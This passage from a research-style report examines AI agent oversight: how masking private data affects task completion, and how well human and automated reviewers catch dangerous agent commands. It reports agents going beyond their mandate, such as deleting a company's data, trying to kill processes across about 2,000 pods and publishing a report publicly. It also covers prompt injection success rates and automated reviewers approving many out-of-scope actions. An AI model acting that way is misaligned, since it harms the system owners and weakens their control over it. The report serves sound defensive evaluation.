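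Masking did little to stop planted instructions from working. In 74 attacks that tried to send data to an outsider, the success rate was 74.3% without masking, 68.9% with masking, and 63.5% when the harness restored real values only for recipients that the user had named. Both reductions could be due to chance. With masking, however, the attacker usually got a placeholder instead of the real value.

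Protection depends heavily on when the harness restores the real values. When it did so while the agent was still planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the text passed to the agent, compared with 1.6% when it waited until an authorised tool call. Waiting did not make the agent's work less helpful.

### What masking costs in finished tasks

The most direct evidence on usefulness comes from agents that look up and change customers' bookings and orders. In *PAAC*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ²-Bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service. They ran the model Gemini 3 Flash without masking and then with a pattern-based tool that masked names, emails, dates and similar identifiers. They also tested their own system, PAAC, in which a small model on the user's device finds sensitive values and replaces them with placeholders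 that indicate their type, and a large model in the cloud plans the work.

| Tasks and masking | Finished without masking | Finished with masking | Private items still sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, pattern-based | 88.7% | 64.0% | 47.4% |
| Airline, PAAC | 84.7% | 64.7% | 5.6% |
| Retail, pattern-based | 59.6% | 31.3% | 21.8% |
| Retail, PAAC | 89.8% | 69.3% | 5.6% |

Masking reduced task completion by 20 to 28 percentage points in all four comparisons. PAAC is more accurate than rival privacy systems, as Yuan and colleagues emphasise, but it still finished far fewer tasks than it did without masking. The pattern-based tool removed details the agent needed and still let through many private items, such as order numbers and addresses. Under a stricter policy that also covered products, PAAC finished 58.5% of retail tasks with its own masking but only 35.1% with the pattern-based tool.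 Better detection can therefore protect more data and let the agent finish more tasks.

How much masking lowers the agent's performance also depends on what a company masks. A milder policy, which masked only private content in the tools' internal records, lowered scores by at most 5.4 points in the same four comparisons.

Masking data with realistic dummy values reduces an agent's helpfulness more than masking it with typed placeholders. On a scale from 0 to 3, Ma and colleagues rated the agent's helpfulness at 2.42 without masking, between 2.10 and 2.25 with placeholders, and 1.69 with dummy values. An example from Yuan and colleagues shows why. Alice has $1,234 in the bank and owes $1,000 in rent, so she will have $234 left. If masking changes the figures to $1,500 and $980, the model may do the subtraction itself and answer $520. If the model is given only the placeholders BALANCE and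 RENT, it has to call a calculator, which receives the real figures.

If Salesforce's agents received fictional values, some of the lost accuracy may have come from the kind of masking. Salesforce describes its masking as swapping in "fictional but realistic approximations", although its training page shows placeholders such as Person_0. ServiceNow's customers can choose between several kinds of substitute, and they should prefer placeholders for any value that an agent might calculate with or act on. Realistic substitutes were slightly harder to reverse in the *SurrogateShield* trial, but that gain doesn't justify the risk of a wrong repair.

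Placeholders fail when the same thing appears in different forms. *PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) tested agents that operate Android phones on tasks that required a hidden value. With placeholders that recognised only exact repeats, the agents finished 8 of 30 tasks in one set of runs and 7 in another. They finished 17 and 20 respectively with the paper's own placeholders, which link different forms of a value and let the agent ask for one part of it, such as the city in an address. IT logs pose the same problem. One server may appear under its full network name, a short name and an IP address, and an agent that sees three placeholders for it may look for a fault on three machines.

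Masking also makes models less accurate at writing database queries. *MaskSQL* (2025) presents a system that hides sensitive terms from a large model while it writes a query. With full masking, 55.66% of the queries returned the right result. Masking only terms related to names, locations and occupations raised this by 7 points but lowered the share of sensitive terms masked by 27 points. Large models without any masking were the most accurate.

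Masking lowers performance much less when the model only has to classify text or answer general questions. Saha and colleagues had models predict from the text of a case whether a state had violated human rights, and their best model scored 0.86 on the original text and 0.84 to 0.86 on masked versions. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks, with and without placeholders. Scores usually fell by less than 5 points on tests of school science, common sense and following instructions, but by 22 to 47 points on a test that required models to find answers in retrieved documents. Consistent placeholders worked much better than blanks, and telling the model that the text was masked made no noticeable difference. The models were from earlier generations, but the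 more capable ones lost the most, so newer models may not do any better.

These results support Salesforce's position on accuracy, at least for agents that have to find and change particular records. UiPath's assurance is believable for writing summaries or sorting tickets by topic, but doubtful as a general statement about agents. However, none of these experiments used UiPath's software.

### The missing test on IT repairs

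None of these experiments tests agents that change IT systems or measures how well a model diagnoses a fault from a masked log. *LLM4Log* (2026), a systematic review of log analysis with language models, lists privacy among the field's important challenges.

The loss could be smaller in IT operations than in customer service. An airline agent has to find and change a particular person's booking, whereas the cause of a technical fault, such as the one in the orders service, seldom depends on who the customer is.

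The loss could also be larger, because detectors treat much of what a log contains as personal. UiPath can mask dates, web addresses and IP addresses, among other types of data. If every IP address were masked, an agent could not see that all the failing servers are in the same part of the network. Administrators can switch masking on or off for each type, but the single setting for IP addresses covers both the retailer's servers and its customers' home connections. The retailer would do better with its own rule that leaves its internal address ranges readable and masks all other addresses.

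The retailer could measure how much masking hinders the agent by recreating past faults in its test environment and having the agent diagnose each one several times with the original log and several times with the masked one. It could also add invented customers' details to the logs before masking them, then count how many of those details reach the model.

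## Whether reviewers catch dangerous actions

Approval protects a system only if the reviewer recognises a dangerous action and stops it. In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, it published a study that tested people and its automated reviewer on the same dangerous commands.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a separate test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

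The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both and 110 by neither.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
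| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the person and the automated reviewer would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. In this setting, that is about 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer alone and 76 points more than the person alone.

The person adds so little partly because people and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands. If their mistakes had been unrelated, people would have stopped about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they stopped 6.

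People also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers approved most of the dangerous commands. If an automated reviewer handled the routine prompts and a fresh person caught 17% of the dangerous commands it missed, the person would stop about 20 more, raising the share stopped by just under 2 percentage points.

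In the earlier invented example of production configuration edits, 2% of edits were wrong, a bad one cost $50,000 and a review cost $20. Without rollback, a person who catches 13.6% of bad edits saves an average of $136 per review, which is more than the review costs. If an automated reviewer has already checked the edit and a person raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points, the saving falls to about $6. But if a bad edit would cost $1 million, the same small gain is worth more than $100 per review. Even a weak human check can therefore be worthwhile for the few actions that could ruin a company.

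### What users approve in ordinary work

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. This does not by itself prove that they are careless, because if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which is more telling. They may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it is dangerous, but they probably had to read it first.

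Many users also choose to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command, and another 43% allow every program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

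These habits show up in accident reports. User review contributed to the accident in 105 of the 290 reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* checks for this. In 80 of those 105, the user had set the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

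Experienced users seem to replace approval with watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. The newsletter Resilient Cyber summarises usage research by Anthropic in which new users let the agent run without approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. This can work for a long programming task whose result a developer can still discard. It is much less useful in production, where the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's data with a single request in nine seconds.

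Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allow such analysis. A model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10 and judged how clearly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

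The comparison favours auto mode but is weaker evidence than the study with testers, because users chose their own mode. People who approve actions manually may work on different systems or give the agent riskier tasks. The flagging could also distort the result. If the safety systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm will be lower in auto mode even if the number of harmful sessions is the same. The share of all sessions that caused serious harm would avoid this problem, but Anthropic does not give it. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may also have run under a broad rule without anyone seeing a prompt.

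### How far the study applies to production approvals

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when customers let it work longer. The company reports that business users who adopt auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests. The testers' results are still hard to dismiss, because the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be chance. The more serious doubts are about what the study measured.

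The study measured only how many dangerous commands each reviewer stopped, and Anthropic does not report how often reviewers wrongly refused safe ones. In Anthropic's earlier tests, an older version of auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls by the company's staff. This suggests that auto mode does not achieve its catch rate by refusing nearly everything.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because the systems were not their own and they would not have to deal with the effects of a bad command. An engineer who would have to repair the orders service has more at stake. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more attentive than usual.

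The prompts also differ from a well-designed production approval. The testers saw a command among dozens of similar requests, while the retailer's engineer in the earlier example sees perhaps one request in a repair, with the file, the proposed change, the evidence and the way to undo it. No group in the study saw requests like this, so the results cannot show how many mistakes such an engineer would catch.

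Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. This advice is consistent with the study if careful review of a rare, important change works much better than clicking through routine prompts. That is plausible, but Anthropic has published no measurement of careful review, so a company that follows the advice should not assume that its engineers will catch most mistakes.

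### What helps people notice

Security researchers studied similar problems long before AI agents, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises their work. Studies found that Android users paid limited attention to permission requests and often did not understand them. Repeated warnings lost their effect as people got used to them. Other studies found that the design of browser warnings changed how people responded, so better prompts may improve on the testers' results.

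Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of agent security. Products usually reserve more informative displays for other requests. For example, they may show a comparison of old and new text for a file edit, or a summary for a whole plan. This may be one reason users reject so many plans and so few commands.

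Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said they were more reluctant to allow destructive actions and privileged access, and that time pressure and trust affected how closely they checked. They may have overstated how carefully they check. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study of code review in which developers' behaviour differed from their stated intentions.

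A working result can also make people stop checking. In early research for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee agents, participants often relied on whether the product visibly worked. A failure could "snap" them back into checking. An engineer who sees the orders service accept addresses again may not notice that the agent also disabled its logging.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best independent evidence on clearer prompts. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as permanently deleting an old timesheet. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the recipient, the amount or the data involved.

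Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones and allowed 94% of the necessary ones. Their catch rate was more than four times that of Anthropic's testers, but plain language may not be the only reason. More than a third of the actions in the simulation were excessive, so participants were often reminded to look for them, and they made only 18 decisions in total. The actions were also milder. Most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users might welcome. Without that action, the group blocked 68% of the excessive ones. But 12 of 34 people approved the permanent deletion, the closest of the seven excessive actions to a dangerous change in IT operations.

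A second group saw only the actions that a model had flagged. The model flagged all seven excessive actions and three necessary ones, and people approved 46% of the excessive ones. Automated review can therefore lose much of its benefit when a person makes the final decision on flagged actions. If the model had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped every excessive action, but also three of the 11 necessary ones.

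A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and later approved 67% of the excessive actions that came back to them. Overall, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less than the group that decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). Yan cannot say why they approved more, because their own rules determined which prompts they saw. Still, "ask" only postpones a decision, so if the orders agent never needs to delete a customer table, the policy should forbid it.

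Prompts can also explain how an action fits with earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tests a display that restates what the user wanted and shows what the next action would complete. For example, reading a customer file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but together they could disclose the file. Reviewers understood more, decided faster and approved fewer unsafe actions with the display than with a log containing the same evidence, although the study was too small to be sure about the difference in unsafe approvals.

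A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a harmless request that looks dangerous, as Anthropic did, and telling staff beforehand that such tests occur. It would need a fair number of tests to estimate the catch rate well. Even if a team stops all 20 test requests, its true catch rate is only probably above 86%, since a team with an 86% catch rate would stop all 20 about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

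### How automated reviewers do on operations tasks

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.
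- When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing, Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account.

These cases show that auto mode can stop serious mistakes in real operations, but they don't show how many it missed. In each case, the reviewer could see the problem by comparing the request with the command. For example, a role with full control did not match a request for "read-only billing access".

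Auto mode does worse when the command looks ordinary and the danger depends on its target or on what the user meant. It missed 17% of the 52 real actions in Anthropic's earlier test, all cases in which the agent had gone too far. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history of the code.

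*Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study by Ji, Li and colleagues (April 2026), tested this weakness with 128 tasks that closely resemble IT operations, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. The requests deliberately left some limits unstated. The study found that 81% of out-of-scope actions got past auto mode, partly because 36.8% of all changes were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without a check. The reviewer missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope actions it did check and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

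Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, repeated the tasks in November with newer versions of three coding agents. The automated reviewers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in Codex and 28 of 35 in Qwen Code. They blocked legitimate actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, so there was no reliable evidence that they could tell the two apart.

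Their decisions also varied, unlike those of a fixed access rule. When Yang and colleagues resubmitted the same 24 actions, Claude Code's reviewer missed 10 one time and 16 another. Resilient Cyber reports that the programmer Simon Willison distrusts AI-based protections against prompt injection because they do not always give the same answer.

For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the reviewers could not have known the limit that the action exceeded. In one task, a user asks for old experiment files to be deleted for a range of tickets without saying whose files they are. The agent should have deleted only the user's own files, but it proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved. Yang and colleagues then added to each request a sentence stating the permitted environment, owner and component or, for code branches, the protected branches. They asked the reviewers to judge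 the same actions again.

| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Legitimate actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Using a stronger model did not help Codex or Qwen Code. Stating the limits reduced both kinds of error, although the improvement for legitimate actions in Codex could be due to chance. The agents benefited even more. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action, and Claude Code's share of correct final results rose from 25% to 94%. The requests were honest, however, so this does not show that agents would respect stated limits when they receive contrary instructions from a user or in planted text.

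Reviewers still made some mistakes when the limits were clear. A command to cancel a job contains only the job's number, and the reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code do not see the query result that names its owner. In a separate test with ten model settings, reviewers given the limits missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the earlier results and 4% with them. Anthropic withholds tool results from its reviewer because they may contain planted instructions. A harness could avoid much of that risk by looking up the owner itself and passing only that field to the reviewer. Codex's reviewer, by contrast, sometimes identified an action as unauthorised by the user but approved it anyway, usually because the action seemed small or easy to reverse.

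Yang and colleagues took the limits from the benchmark's answers, so the limits were always complete and correct. A company would have to write its own, which is as hard as writing the access policy for a task. It should then enforce as many of those limits as it can with fixed rules, and leave the automated reviewer to judge what the rules cannot express.

These results also qualify the finding that a person adds only 0.6 points. Anthropic's testers looked for a command that was plainly dangerous as written, which an automated reviewer is good at spotting. But an engineer who asked for old files to be deleted, unlike the automated reviewer, knows whose files they meant. No study has yet tested people on these tasks, but a person may add much more on them if the prompt shows who owns the files.

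Results against deliberate attacks were better. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic reports that auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts for Anthropic against each combination of model and settings. Without a reviewer, 0.09% of attempts succeeded against three Claude models and 19.03% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With auto mode, none succeeded against the Claude models, but they had already resisted nearly all the attacks without it. Codex's automated reviewer lowered the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol to 5.83%, a reduction of about 69%. OpenAI has since released a new version, which may do better.

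### How much companies let agents do alone

Coding tools are moving away from requiring human approval by default. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive terminal sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless a user or company chooses otherwise.

Companies appear to be moving the same way, though surveys differ on how far. In October 2026, Illumio, which sells tools for limiting which systems can connect to each other, published a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of them said they had handed over to AI some decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. A company that stopped reviewing one minor kind of action could answer yes, so the figure does not mean that 70% of organisations have given up approval.

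Far fewer would let AI make major changes alone. Lagonsin (2026), in *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, reports that 29% would let it deploy code changes without supervision and 26% would let it grant or revoke access. An undated survey by another security company, Darktrace, found that only 14% of security professionals let AI take corrective action on its own in their security operations, while 70% required human approval. The surveys covered different people and different kinds of work, so both sets of figures could be right.

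Checking an agent's actions afterwards is often no substitute for review beforehand, since only 49% of Illumio's respondents could see and audit every action an agent takes. Most agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter named an explicit list of permitted actions among their two main controls. Illumio sells products that limit access, so it has an interest in such findings.

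In a survey by Rubrik, which sells backup and recovery software, more than 80% of respondents said that overseeing agents manually takes more work than the agents save, and 88% said they could not undo an agent's actions without disrupting their systems. If the 88% figure is roughly right, most companies do not yet have the tested rollback that would let them safely drop human approval for production changes.
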